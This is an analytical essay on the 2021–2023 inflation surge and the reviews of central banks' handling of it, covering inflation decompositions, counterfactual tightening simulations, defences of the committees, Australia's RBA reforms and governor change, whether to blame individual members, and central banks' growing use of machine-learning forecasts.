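If feedback is weak, a price shock that starts out five times as large as the labour-market effect is the smaller of the two by the third quarter, but if feedback is strong, inflation is still half a point above normal after a year. Central bankers who "look through" a jump in oil prices, leaving interest rates alone because they expect the jump to fade, are assuming that feedback is weak.

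To find out which case applied, Bernanke and Blanchard tested whether relationships from the calm decades before the pandemic could account for the inflation that followed. They estimated the equations on quarterly American data from 1990 to 2019, letting each variable act with delays of up to a year. They included price shocks from energy, food and shortages, and measured job-market tightness by the number of vacancies per unemployed person.

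To calculate each cause's share, the economist then starts the estimated equations at the end of 2019 and feeds in the actual energy prices, food prices, shortages and vacancies, which gives the model's path for inflation. Running the model again with energy prices at a neutral level, for example, gives a lower path. The difference between the two paths is energy's contribution, including its later effects through expectations and wages. Because the equations are linear, the separate contributions add up to the model's total. Any difference between that total and actual inflation is unexplained.

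By this method, most of the American surge that began in 2021 came from price shocks, and the labour market contributed modestly at first and more later. In the wage equation, the coefficients on vacancies per unemployed person sum to 0.693 and those on past wage growth to 0.46. The vacancy ratio rose from just under 1 in April 2021 to about 1.9 a year later, the highest on record. A rise of 0.9 adds about 0.6 points to annual wage growth directly, and about 1.2 points once higher wage growth has fed into later wage growth, if expectations do not change. American inflation rose by several times as much. The catch-up coefficient was close to zero, so workers did not recover the purchasing power they had lost, and the feedback from prices to wages was weak.

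Shortages had hardly varied before 2020, so Bernanke and Blanchard estimated the price equation on data that included the pandemic. Its account of the surge is therefore weaker evidence than the rest of the exercise, because the equation was partly fitted to the surge. They measured shortages by the number of Google searches for the word "shortage", though other measures gave similar results.

Ten central banks then applied the model to their own economies, and *An Analysis of Postpandemic Inflation in 11 Economies* (Bernanke and Blanchard 2024) compared the results with those for the United States. In nearly every economy, price shocks had sharp effects that faded quickly, and tight labour markets had small effects that lasted. A typical tightening of the labour market raised inflation after a year by 1.0 percentage point in the United States but had no effect in Japan. Wage catch-up with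 past inflation was close to zero except in Belgium and, to a much lesser extent, Spain. The 1970s had been different, presumably because many contracts then raised wages automatically with prices and people had stopped expecting low inflation.

Central banks produced most of these results, which are favorable to them. Jonathan Haskel, then a member of the Bank of England's policy committee, worked on the British version. The central banks' involvement is a reason to examine the assumptions but not to dismiss the findings, since the model is small enough for an outsider to rerun.

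### What the model takes as given

The most important assumption in Bernanke and Blanchard's model is that energy prices, food prices, shortages and labour-market tightness are determined outside it. They acknowledge that government spending may have tightened the labour market and also raised world food and energy prices, worsened shortages, and helped firms pass their costs on to customers. Their model "cannot settle these issues". They point to the joint rise in a wide range of commodity prices between early 2020 and mid-2022 as a sign of strong demand. A "price shock" in their tables is something that raised prices without first raising wages, and they do not claim that such shocks were supply problems or unrelated to policy.

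Domenico Giannone, then at the IMF, and Giorgio Primiceri of Northwestern University drop that assumption and reach nearly the opposite result in *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, presented at the ECB's annual conference in July 2024. They start from what a forecaster would have predicted at the end of 2019 and attribute the departures from that forecast to demand and supply. They distinguish the two by how prices and output move, since a rise in demand increases both, whereas a loss of supply raises prices and lowers output. The pandemic at first reduced both demand and supply. Demand then recovered faster than expected and rose above its old level while supply was still recovering. They estimate that unexpectedly strong demand was the main cause of inflation in both the euro area and the United States, and that it also accounted for most of the rise in energy prices.

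The share of inflation attributed to demand can depend heavily on what is assumed to have caused energy prices and shortages. In a hypothetical case, inflation is 6 points above target, and a decomposition that takes energy prices as given attributes 3 points to energy, 2 to shortages and 1 to the labour market. If demand acted only through the labour market, it caused a sixth of the excess inflation. If strong demand also caused half the rise in energy prices and half the shortages, its contribution is 3.5 points, more than half of the excess, with the same prices, wages and output.

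Whether a review should treat energy prices as external depends on how much the country's policy affects them. New Zealand is too small for its interest rate to affect the price of oil, so a reviewer of its central bank can reasonably take that price as given. A reviewer of the Federal Reserve cannot, because American demand helps to set world prices. Several smaller central banks can each say truthfully that energy prices came from abroad, even though their combined stimulus helped to raise those prices. Reviews of individual central banks will never attribute that part of the increase to anyone.

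Demand also rose for reasons other than policy, as people spent savings they had built up in lockdown and foreigners bought more exports. In one set of euro area estimates that isolates the effect of policy, it contributed about 1.5 percentage points of the 10.6% inflation peak, roughly 0.9 from monetary policy and 0.6 from government budgets. On those figures, the ECB's low rates and bond purchases contributed to inflation but were far from the main cause.

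American researchers disagree more widely. According to Bernanke and Blanchard's account of the literature, Luca Gagliardone and Mark Gertler attribute the surge to the Federal Reserve's commitment to high employment while oil prices were rising, and Stephen Cecchetti and his co-authors criticize it for not tightening in advance. The Cecchetti group also argues that inflation responds more sharply to demand when the economy is overheated, whereas Bernanke and Blanchard found that a linear relationship fitted the wage data reasonably well. Reviewers who accept the Cecchetti group's argument will blame more of the inflation on the policymakers who let the economy overheat.

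### What earlier tightening would have achieved

A counterfactual simulation keeps the model's estimated shocks, replaces the actual path of interest rates with another, and recalculates inflation, output and jobs. In *Simulating the effects of different monetary policy settings after COVID-19*, published by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand on 29 September 2025, Cherry and Kendall compared the actual interest rates set by the bank's monetary policy committee over the 2021–2024 tightening cycle with two alternatives, which differed in timing, in how strongly rates responded and in how much the committee knew.

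In the milder alternative, the committee raised rates earlier and faster, and inflation peaked lower but still stayed high for a long time. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Strong progress made on post-COVID-19 recommendations for monetary policy* (2025) says this would have made inflation "slightly lower" in 2022. In the stricter alternative, the committee had to keep inflation inside the 1% to 3% target band throughout. That required far higher interest rates, and the Bank thought the economy would probably have done worse than in the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment in New Zealand roughly doubled. Cherry and Kendall add that even a committee with perfect foresight could hardly have done this while following its remit, which required it to support employment and avoid unnecessary instability.

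Giannone and Primiceri ran similar exercises for the ECB, simulating an earlier tightening, a policy that cancelled all the effect of demand on inflation, and strict targeting of 2%. They found that keeping inflation near the target would have substantially reduced output and "severely hampered an already anaemic recovery". In *Discussion of "The drivers of post-pandemic inflation"*, her comments at the same conference, Nechio (2024) summarised them as finding that the ECB's loose policy had contributed significantly to the recovery.

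This result is surprising for economists who blame demand. The textbook advice is that a central bank should offset a surge in demand, because doing so steadies both prices and output. In their account, the surge arrived while supply was still depressed, so removing it would have left output weak. But lower output is a loss only if the economy could have sustained the higher level. If supply had shrunk, some of the output that low interest rates preserved came from overheating and would have had to fall eventually. How much is hard to say, because nobody measures sustainable output directly.

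Bernanke made the same point without a simulation. He told the Treasury Committee that avoiding inflation entirely would have meant throwing the economy into "essentially, a depression", and that "significant inflation was unavoidable". The first claim is hard to dispute, but it supports the second only if "significant" is read modestly. Even if a central bank could not have kept inflation at 2%, British inflation might have peaked at 9% instead of 11.1%.

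The strict New Zealand scenario has the same weakness. Hardly any critic thought the committee should have held inflation under 3% in every quarter of 2022, so the heavy economic damage in that scenario does little to answer their criticism. The milder scenario addresses the criticism they actually made, and its results depend a good deal on how it was designed.

Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so any alternative policy that begins with the 2021 tightening cycle could have done little to lower the mid-2022 peak. It also takes the 2020 easing as given, which is the decision Michael Reddell most wants to question. A simulation starting in mid-2020 might have found a larger effect, but the committee would have needed remarkable foresight to act that early.

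The model is also the Bank's own forecasting system. If it understated how much demand was adding to inflation in 2021, it will also understate how much a cut in demand would have reduced inflation. Cherry and Kendall concede that they assumed interest rates work as they have in the past and have linear effects. Under the curved relationship that Cecchetti and others favour, tightening reduces inflation more, for the same loss of jobs, when the economy is overheated. Because New Zealand's economy had overheated so much, the assumption of linear effects may matter more there than elsewhere.

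Two other omissions bias the simulation toward earlier tightening. It leaves out the uncertainty the committee faced and the chance of a worse outcome than the one that occurred. Cherry and Kendall point out that if the economy had weakened in late 2021, earlier tightening would have done damage. Reviewers should weigh that risk, because the committee had to choose without knowing the outcome, while the simulation scores each choice only on what happened.

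The comparison of earlier and later tightening also needs to run to the end of the cycle. RNZ's *Reserve Bank could have responded quicker to tackle Covid inflation* (2025) reports that Orr, the governor at the time, said it was necessary to "engineer" a recession. If Orphanides and Archer are right that the delay made the later rate rises larger, earlier tightening would have caused some job losses in 2022 but prevented some in 2024. A figure for inflation in 2022 alone leaves out those later jobs.

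Neither the Federal Reserve's 2025 review nor Bernanke's review of the Bank of England relied on a simulation of this kind for 2021. MPs who wanted to know how an earlier rate rise would have affected Britain had little evidence beyond Bernanke's testimony.

### The hindsight defence

Central banks have relied on two main defences. One is that their decisions were reasonable on what they knew.

1. A committee should answer for what it knew, or should have known, when it decided.
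2. The evidence available in 2021 pointed to a short burst of inflation.
3. On that evidence, leaving interest rates low was at least as good as raising them.
4. Therefore the committee made no policy error in 2021.

Both sides accept the first premise, which is the definition of a policy error. The second is true of some months and false of others. In February 2021, Action Forex's *Resolute* (2021), a commentary on the New Zealand decision, was "comfortable" forecasting no change in the policy rate until 2024. Six months later, ANZ Research's *RBNZ Monetary Policy Statement* (2021) reported that the committee's projections implied two rate rises by the end of the year and a policy rate of 2.14% by September 2024. A reviewer therefore has to assess the second premise meeting by meeting, not for 2021 as a whole.

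American officials had conflicting evidence about the job market. Unemployment at the end of 2021 was about the same as before the pandemic, when there was no sign of inflation, but vacancies per unemployed person had soared. The two measures normally move together, with a correlation of −0.88 before the pandemic, so officials had some reason to keep using the familiar one. How harshly to judge them depends on which decomposition of inflation is right. If Bernanke and Blanchard are right that the labour market contributed little at first, an official who had watched vacancies closely would have raised the inflation forecast by perhaps a percentage point and still missed badly. If Giannone and Primiceri are right that strong demand was the main cause, officials could see some of the reasons for it. Congress passed relief packages worth $900 billion in December 2020 and $1.9 trillion in March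 2021, yet FOMC participants still expected inflation to be close to 2% by 2023.

Blanchard and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, warned of high inflation at the time, which weakens the claim that the danger was visible only afterwards. Their forecasts were, if anything, too low. But they expected the inflation to come through the labour market, and on Blanchard's own later estimates it came first through goods. Getting the reason partly wrong matters less for setting interest rates than for judging whether a committee overlooked good evidence, so the warnings are weaker evidence against the committees than they look.

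In *Covid-era monetary policy independent review*, Reddell (2026) gave the reviewers of New Zealand's central bank his blog posts, written almost daily through much of the pandemic. Because he wrote them at the time, they do not rely on hindsight. He notes that he was not making economic forecasts and often started from the Bank's published ones. His record can therefore show that the Bank's policy was open to question given its own forecasts, but not that anyone had a better forecast.

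The third premise is the weakest part of the defence. Even if a short burst of inflation was the most likely outcome, a committee has to weigh the chance of a long one. In August 2021 the New Zealand committee said that the approach with least regrets was to reduce stimulus further, but a new lockdown led it to wait until October. The delay was short and the reason for it was decent. But given that statement, the committee cannot argue that the evidence still favoured low rates by August, so the argument about whether it acted too late has to concern the first half of the year.

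Paul Conway, the Reserve Bank's chief economist, told RNZ that earlier tightening would have been difficult given the data at the time and might have conflicted with the employment objective the committee then had. His point about employment is hard to reconcile with earlier assurances from Orr and the Bank that the objective had made no difference. If the objective did hold the committee back in 2021, Orphanides and Archer were right about the 2018 law; otherwise, it does not excuse the committee for not tightening earlier.

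Committees elsewhere relied on looking through supply shocks. The model's results partly support this practice, because expectations stayed anchored and catch-up was weak, which are the conditions under which it works. Bernanke told MPs that the problem was a long series of shocks from mid-2021 to mid-2022, when officials could not know whether any one of them was the last. He said oil markets, with billions of dollars at stake, had "no inkling" that high prices would last so long. This is a fairly good excuse for the forecast of each shock, but a weaker one for applying a rule meant for a single shock four or five times in a row without ever asking whether the assumption behind it had failed.

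### The shared-error defence

The other defence appeals to company.

1. Nearly all central banks and private forecasters expected the inflation to fade.
2. When nearly everyone competent draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, the conclusion was reasonable.
3. A committee does not deserve blame for acting on a reasonable conclusion.
4. Therefore no single committee deserves blame for 2021.

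The Riksbank economists' comparison of ten central banks, and Bernanke's of the Bank of England with outside forecasters, make the first premise close to a fact. The second holds only if the forecasters reached their views separately. Statisticians have a formula for this. If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If the errors of twenty forecasters were all as closely related as those of the Bank of England and the average outsider, with a correlation of 0.97, their agreement would be worth 1.03 opinions. Counting heads adds almost nothing.

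But this does not refute the defence, because a correlation of 0.97 could have arisen in two ways. The forecasters may have copied each other and the central bank, or used the same models estimated on the same calm decades. Or they may have worked separately and all missed a war that nobody could have foreseen. When Harriett Baldwin asked Bernanke about groupthink, he answered that it might be that, or that most of the evidence simply pointed one way. He also told the Treasury Committee that it was reasonable to leave the 1970s out of the models, because the economy has changed since, but that policymakers should know the lessons of that decade. His work with Blanchard supports leaving the 1970s out. Equations estimated on data from 1990 onwards described wages and expectations after 2020 quite well once the shocks were known, but nobody had forecast the shocks.

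The third premise is that a profession's usual practice sets the standard of care, which courts have sometimes rejected. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand ruled on two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive weather forecasts, and hardly any tug owners supplied them. Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The comparison with central banks is loose, since a radio was cheap and obviously useful, but some of the precautions that reviewers later recommended were also easy to take. For example, the Bank of England could have published a scenario in August 2021 in which gas prices kept rising, without needing a better forecast.

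The defence that the committees shared a forecast is also incomplete, because they made different decisions. The forecast cannot explain why New Zealand's committee raised its rate nine months before the ECB. Their economies differed, which explains part of the difference in timing, but some committees may also have weighed the risks better or made fewer promises. A reviewer can examine those differences without settling who should have foreseen the surge.

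### Which charges a reviewer can press

The best-supported conclusion is that inflation would have gone well above target under any policy that a government or its voters would have tolerated. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand found this using its own forecasting model, and Giannone and Primiceri found it for the euro area, even though they attribute most of the inflation to demand. Because the two disagree about the cause, their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than agreement among forecasters using the same model.

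Earlier tightening would almost certainly have lowered peak inflation, but it is unclear by how much. The estimate that it would have done so slightly comes from an institution assessing its own policy with a linear model. The effect could be larger if the relationship between demand and inflation is nonlinear, but no simulation so far supports the claim that prompt action would have prevented the surge. An estimate of the share of inflation caused by policy is of little use unless it states its assumption about commodity prices. A careful reviewer would publish two estimates, one that takes those prices as given and one that allows demand to affect them.

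Central banks could have done most to lower the 2022 inflation peak by raising rates between mid-2020 and mid-2021, but the evidence for doing so was thin at the time, and they have a good case that criticism of those decisions relies on hindsight. By the last months of 2021 the evidence was strong. Raising rates then would have been too late to lower the peak much, though it could still have shortened the period of high inflation that followed. A reviewer can therefore say with reasonable confidence that a committee that left rates near zero in late 2021 judged risk poorly and was responsible for some of the persistence of inflation in 2023. The more serious charge, that the committee caused the surge, depends on decisions it made when almost nobody, including most of its later critics, was calling for a different policy.

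## What followed the reviews: Australia and the question of individual responsibility

The case for reviewing a policy committee depends partly on someone having the power to act on the findings. Australia is the strongest test of that premise because its reviewers had wider terms of reference than any others in this period, and the politician who appointed them could ask parliament to change the law.

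### What the Australian reviewers examined

Jim Chalmers, Australia's treasurer, announced the review in July 2022, soon after the RBA had raised its interest rate for the first time in more than a decade. He appointed Carolyn Wilkins, a former senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, Renée Fry-McKibbin, an economist at the Australian National University, and Gordon de Brouwer, a senior public servant. They drew on hundreds of interviews and submissions, 12 focus groups, staff papers for the RBA's board, and papers they commissioned from outside economists, including Orphanides. Their report, *An RBA fit for the future*, came out in April 2023.

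The Australian reviewers looked back over three decades, concentrating on the low inflation of 2016–2019, the pandemic and the surge. They chose to assess how well the board had made its decisions rather than whether interest rates had been at the right level overall. Bernanke's work had a similar limit, but the Australian reviewers had more scope. They read what staff had told the board and asked whether members had known enough to disagree, while Bernanke did not read the record of what British policymakers had argued in 2021.

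The board of the Reserve Bank of Australia consisted of the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury and six outsiders, who spent a day or two a month on the job. Members received their papers on a Friday for a meeting the following Tuesday that lasted less than four hours. The board decided by broad agreement, recorded no votes and had not gone against a recommendation from the bank's executives in at least ten years. A code of conduct stopped the outside members from discussing monetary policy in public, and they did not testify to parliament. Some people told the reviewers that the board served as a "pub test", a check on how the public might react to a decision.

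### The yield target and the promise about 2024

The reviewers' most detailed criticism concerns the RBA's yield target, a policy that no comparable central bank introduced in the pandemic. In March 2020 the RBA promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary to keep the return on three-year bonds at about 0.25%, and later at 0.1%. While investors believe such a promise, the central bank needs to buy few bonds, because nobody will sell for less than it is offering. If inflation rises and investors expect higher interest rates, they rush to sell, and the central bank must either buy huge quantities at a price it thinks too high or break its promise.

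In mid-2019 staff had given the board a paper on what to do if interest rates reached their floor. Their preferred package did not include a yield target, and they noted the risks of guidance tied to a date. Nine months later the board approved a package that included a yield target. The written papers did not explain the change and paid little attention to how the bank would end the policy. In September 2020 the bank extended the target to a bond maturing in April 2024, without consulting the board, according to the reviewers. In October the governor, Philip Lowe, indicated in a speech that interest rates were unlikely to rise for at least three years. Members knew that the bank's forecasts implied this, but nobody had asked them to decide on the new guidance. By February 2021 the official wording was that the conditions for a rise would not be met before 2024.

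In mid-2021 some senior staff told Lowe that the bank should drop the target. The board did not hear about this, and it received only one written paper on an exit strategy while the policy was in place. When inflation came in higher than expected that October, the yield on the target bond jumped and the RBA did not buy bonds to bring it down. Lowe had not consulted the board before he stopped carrying out its decision, which the reviewers called a governance flaw. The board formally ended the policy the following week. Many Australians had understood the bank's guidance about 2024 as a commitment, and some told the reviewers that the first rate rise, in May 2022, was a broken promise.

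The board approved large bond purchases in November 2020 with similarly thin advice. Staff told members that the economic effect would probably be small and described the financial risks without quantifying them. The bank later estimated that the purchases would cost it between A$35 billion and A$58 billion, and that they had added A$13.5 billion to real output over three years. These figures measure different things, since a central bank's loss is largely a payment to commercial banks and not lost output, but members needed estimates of both when deciding on the purchases.

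These findings come close to a verdict of policy error, because they concern what the board should have known. But the reviewers wrote repeatedly that the board did not "receive or request" the analysis it needed. This wording is fair, since executives could have offered the analysis and members could have asked for it, but it leaves open whether the executives or the members were more at fault.

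The reviewers were milder about the surge itself because they thought it was too early for a firm verdict. They concluded that, with hindsight, the board was too slow to reduce its support. Staff had watched wages for signs of lasting inflation and paid too little attention to other costs. The alternative scenarios they gave the board in 2021 covered health and spending but not higher supply costs. The reviewers also suspected that the bank's guidance had affected its forecasts, because a higher inflation forecast might have forced the bank to abandon the date in its guidance. They cited an estimate by the economist Chris Murphy that government spending and monetary policy together added 3.0 percentage points to inflation in 2022. He attributed only 0.6 points of this to monetary policy being looser than usual for the conditions.

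The reviewers also found a possible mistake in a quiet period before the surge, which a review of the surge alone would have missed. Between 2016 and 2019 the RBA kept its interest rate at 1.5% for 30 meetings in a row, even though it expected inflation to rise no higher than the bottom of its target range. Isaac Gross and Andrew Leigh estimated that this put the equivalent of 270,000 people out of work for a year. Leigh was a government minister by the time the review appeared, so their estimate calls for some caution.

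### From 51 recommendations to a new law

The reviewers made 51 recommendations, 24 for the RBA, 17 for the government and 10 for both. The government accepted them all in principle on the day it released the report. The table shows the status of the main ones as of the RBA's *Progress Report on the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia*, dated December 2025.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2025 |
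|---|---|
| A specialist Monetary Policy Board, with a separate board to oversee management | In force since 1 March 2025 |
| Price stability and full employment as the two objectives of monetary policy | In the amended law |
| Aim for the midpoint of the 2% to 3% inflation target | In the agreement between the treasurer and the bank since December 2023 |
| End the treasurer's power to overrule the bank | Not adopted |
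| Eight longer meetings a year instead of 11, with a press conference after each | Adopted |
| Publish the count of votes, without names | Adopted |
| Outside members to speak in public at least once a year | Adopted |
| Publish board papers after five years | Adopted, but after seven years |
| An outsider to chair the board that oversees management | The governor chairs it for at least five years |
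| A group of outside economists to advise the policy board | Planned for mid-2026 |

Australia therefore satisfies the fifth premise better than any other country with a review. Parliament amended the central bank's governing law within 20 months of the report. The yield-target finding also led directly to the boards and the executives agreeing in writing who is responsible for what.

The government had to drop its plan to abolish the treasurer's power to overrule the bank, because it needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and they wanted to keep the power. No treasurer has ever used it. The reviewers thought it weakened the bank's independence. However, a treasurer who used it would have to explain the decision to parliament, which is close to the public objection that Paul Tucker asks elected politicians to make.

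By the RBA's count, it and the government had addressed 41 of the 51 recommendations. The 41 include three that the government rejected or altered, as the bank acknowledges. They also include the publication of board papers, which the bank does not list as altered, although it added two years to the delay before their release. The reviewers had asked for a public progress report by June 2025, but it came six months late. The bank is candid in places, conceding for example that more work is needed before all staff feel safe to speak up. But Michele Bullock, the governor, introduced the report as chair of the board overseeing the reforms, so the bank was again assessing itself, a practice the reviewers had compared with "grading one's own exam".

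Acting on a review also does not necessarily correct the mistake that prompted it. The reviewers wanted more economists on the policy board and cited the committees of the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve as successful models. Both committees misjudged inflation in 2021 at least as badly as the RBA did, and the Federal Reserve also constrained itself with promises. The reviewers acknowledged that nobody can know how a different board would have done. Specialists would probably have asked better questions about the yield target, because its risks were technical and staff had already identified some of them. There is much less reason to think they would have foreseen 7.8% inflation.

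### The change of governor

Lowe's seven-year term was due to end in September 2023. His two predecessors had each served ten years, so an extension was possible. In July 2023 Chalmers announced that Bullock, Lowe's deputy, would replace him.

Unlike New Zealand's first review, the Australian one appeared early enough to affect the choice of governor. It also described two decisions that Lowe had taken without the board. But the reviewers did not recommend anyone for the job, and Chalmers cited none of their findings against Lowe. He stressed Bullock's experience and the value of fresh leadership. If he had been acting on the reviewers' criticism that the institution was inward-looking, he probably would not have chosen someone who had worked there since 1985.

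Lowe's standing had suffered before the review appeared. In November 2022 he apologised to people who had borrowed because of the bank's guidance that rates were unlikely to rise until 2024. By the time Chalmers decided to replace him, the bank had raised its rate 12 times, from 0.1% to 4.1%. The review probably made it easier to replace him, because a large reform programme gave the government a respectable reason to want a new leader. No published evidence shows that the review did more than that.

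Because Chalmers gave no verdict on Lowe's performance, the decision not to reappoint him was also a poor sanction. A later governor cannot tell whether Lowe lost the post for keeping rates low, for promising to keep them low, or for raising them. Refusing to reappoint a governor for raising rates would be the kind of political pressure that central bank independence is meant to prevent.

Every outside member still serving on the old board moved to one of the two new boards, as the reviewers had recommended for continuity. Ian Harper, a member since 2016, joined the Monetary Policy Board. So did Fry-McKibbin, one of the three reviewers whose report had helped to create it. The head of the Treasury, who had been a voting member of the old board in 2021, sat on the three-person panel that recommended candidates to the treasurer.

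The reforms also reduced the government's power over outside members. Outside members could previously serve any number of terms, so a treasurer could decline to reappoint one who had done badly. They now serve a single five-year term, much as Levin had recommended, with an extension of up to a year if the board needs it. They have to explain themselves more than before, but they no longer risk being denied another full term.

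### Consequences compared

In the table, the delay is measured from December 2021, by which time the evidence for raising rates was strong.

| Review | Delay | Recommendations | Laws changed because of it | Office-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, November 2022 | 11 months | Nine areas for improvement, chosen by the bank | None | Governor reappointed two days earlier |
| Australia, April 2023 | 16 months | 51, all accepted in principle | Reserve Bank Act, amended in 2024 | Governor not reappointed; no finding given as the reason |
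| Britain, April 2024 | 28 months | 12, all welcomed | None | None affected |
| United States, August 2025 | 44 months | None from outsiders; the FOMC rewrote its own strategy | None | Chair left that post when his term ended in 2026 |
| New Zealand, September 2026 | 57 months | 12, under consideration | None so far | Governor of the time had already left |

Nobody in the table is known to have lost a post or a reappointment because of a reviewer's finding, and Lowe's is the only doubtful case. Adrian Orr, who led New Zealand's central bank throughout the surge, resigned in March 2025 during a dispute with the government about the bank's budget, months before ministers approved the independent review. Powell won a second term as chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2022, when US inflation was above 8%, and the president who later replaced him wanted lower rates. In Sweden, Stefan Ingves retired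 as governor at the end of 2022, before the evaluation of that year's policy appeared.

Timing explains part of this. Orphanides and Archer gave the most direct verdict of policy error almost five years after the event, by which time the governor had left. A faster review could appear while the decision-makers were still in office, but its reviewers would know less about the consequences. The Australian reviewers published while inflation was still around 7%, so they left the surge to future reviewers. Legislators may also have decided, without saying so, that nobody deserved to lose their job.

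### The case for naming individuals

Members of a policy committee accept their power as individuals. They can vote against a proposal and explain why, and they can resign. When a reviewer concludes that "the committee" was slow, the criticism falls on a body whose membership changes, and each member can privately blame the others. This was part of Michael Reddell's objection to New Zealand's 2026 report.

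A collective verdict can also weaken the incentive to prepare. Suppose a board has nine members and each of the other eight independently votes with the governor nine times in ten. One member's vote decides the outcome only if the other eight split four against four. The chance of that is 70 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 220, so a member who prepares thoroughly will almost never change the decision. If nobody outside the room knows how members voted, preparation does little for their reputation either. The Australian reviewers made a similar point, arguing that a duty to speak in public would discourage members from relying on their colleagues' work.

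Collective blame is also unfair to members who were right. In November 2021 the Bank of England's committee voted seven to two to leave Bank Rate at 0.1%. The two who wanted a rise, Dave Ramsden and Michael Saunders, had the better case on the evidence of that month. The Bank publishes each member's vote, so anyone can see who wanted a rise. Australia's board recorded no votes in 2021, so its reviewers could not have told from the published record which members, if any, had wanted one.

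Yet the British example also shows that publishing votes by name makes it possible to judge individual members but does not ensure that anyone will. None of the seven lost a seat over that vote, and Bernanke could not assess it under his terms of reference.

### The case for leaving blame out

Accident investigators have long separated finding causes from assigning blame. Under international civil aviation rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and American law bars lawyers from using the federal accident board's findings in a suit for damages. The reasoning is that a pilot who expects punishment will say as little as possible, so investigators will miss problems, such as a confusing instrument, that will mislead other pilots.

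There is some evidence that this works. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, reports rose from a handful a year to several hundred. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but investigators need to know about problems to fix them.

The Australian review suggests that central banks have the same difficulty. Many RBA staff told the reviewers they saw an advantage in expressing views that matched their managers'. The advice to drop the yield target in mid-2021 reached the governor but went no further. Some staff would probably have kept quiet if they had expected the reviewers to use such accounts to blame individuals.

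The Federal Reserve provides more direct evidence about committee members. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its policy meetings after five years, including those of earlier meetings, when most members had not known that anyone was keeping a record. Economists could therefore compare the committee's discussions before and after its members knew that the public would read them. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in the discussion. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later used software to analyse the text and found that less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but also interacted less with their colleagues. The three economists judged the change beneficial on balance.

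The comparison with aviation has limits. Flying produces thousands of minor incidents a year to learn from, while an inflation surge may come once in a generation. Crash investigators often depend on what the crew remember, whereas a central bank's forecasts and papers are already in writing. Aviation also still holds individuals responsible. Regulators can suspend a careless pilot's licence and courts can try a reckless one, but separate bodies investigate accidents to learn from them.

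### Published votes and protected witnesses

This suggests treating staff and voting members differently. A review should protect what staff say, because reviewers need their candour and staff who write forecasts, unlike members, have not accepted public power. Members' votes are public acts. Publishing a vote reveals far less than publishing a transcript, so the conformity that researchers found at the Federal Reserve is a weaker argument against publishing votes.

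Blame should also depend on what each person knew and could do. A governor who leaves the board out of a decision is more responsible for it than an outside member who worked two days a month and learned of it afterwards, though the outside member may still be at fault for never asking how the policy would end. Judging the board as a whole overstates the outside member's part in abandoning the yield target and understates the governor's. Levin therefore wanted all members to serve full time with similar access to staff, because it is hard to hold people equally responsible without equal influence. He also proposed separating the posts of governor and chair, and publishing majority, concurring and dissenting opinions as a court does.

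The Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia adopted a weaker version of this. It proposed that outside members work about a day a week, with staff support, and that the governor remain chair. It recommended publishing the number of votes on each side but not the names, because naming members might discourage frank discussion and expose them to lobbying. The reviewers admitted they knew of no evidence of such lobbying in countries that publish names.

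The limits of the new arrangement are already clear. In July 2025 the Monetary Policy Board surprised investors by voting six to three to leave its rate unchanged. The vote count is useful for guessing the next decision, but the public did not learn which members had disagreed. Outside members now speak in public at least once a year, but they do so to explain the board's thinking. The reviewers did not propose that they testify to parliament as British members do.

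Britain also has a way to protect discussion while publishing votes. Kevin Warsh, who reviewed the Bank of England's openness in 2014, was impressed by how freely members tried out ideas on the first day of their meetings. He recommended keeping that discussion off the record and waiting eight years to publish transcripts of only the later sessions, when members explain their decisions. A reviewer working sooner could ask for the transcripts in confidence and compare what members said with how they voted.

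Nobody has yet used votes, transcripts and protected interviews together to judge how individual members performed in 2021. Australia's next chance comes in 2030, when the RBA and the Treasury are due to begin the first of their five-yearly reviews of the policy framework and its tools. The RBA will therefore help to lead reviews of its own work. The reviewers recommended releasing board papers after five years, which would have let outsiders check the first review's findings against the Monetary Policy Board's first papers in 2030. The bank chose seven years, so they will have to wait until 2032.

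## Tracing a policy error made by an AI system

Reviewers of the 2021–2023 surge judged decisions made by people. Central banks now also use machine learning, in which software learns rules from data, and researchers are testing whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can imitate a policy committee. If inflation goes badly wrong again, a reviewer may have to work out how much of the mistake came from such a system and who is responsible for it.

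### Forecasting, advising and deciding

A central bank could use AI in three ways. A model can supply a forecast, which officials weigh with other evidence before choosing an interest rate. It can recommend a rate that a committee then votes to adopt, in which case much of the reasoning may have come from the model. Or it can set the rate itself, so that no official chose that rate, although somebody chose to hand the decision over.

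Central banks already use AI for forecasting. The ECB has used a quantile regression forest in preparing policy decisions since the end of 2022, according to *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026). A forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods by questions such as whether wage growth was above 3%, and finds the inflation that followed similar periods. The forest combines the results into a range of likely outcomes. The ECB's version draws on 60 indicators, and staff compare its range with the official projection. For two quarters of 2025 the range lay mostly or wholly above the projection, and inflation excluding energy and food turned out 0.2 points higher than projected. Arce and colleagues work for the ECB, and four quarters of fairly calm inflation are not a demanding test.

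Since 2023, the Czech National Bank has compared its economists' forecasts with those of a machine-learning model made up of 1,000 decision trees, giving both the same data and deadline. The bank's governor, Aleš Michl, described the results in a lecture, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reported that the economists' average error in estimating the current quarter's output growth was 0.21 percentage points and the model's was 0.22. Michl says that for now "the judge remains human", but he expects the model to outperform the economists soon.

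Most central banks' economics departments now add machine learning or other AI to their traditional models, according to a 2026 survey described in Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. In another survey, described in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, over 60% of respondents said that AI did not yet support their core operations. Both can be true, since an economist may use AI every day at a bank that does not use it in rate decisions.

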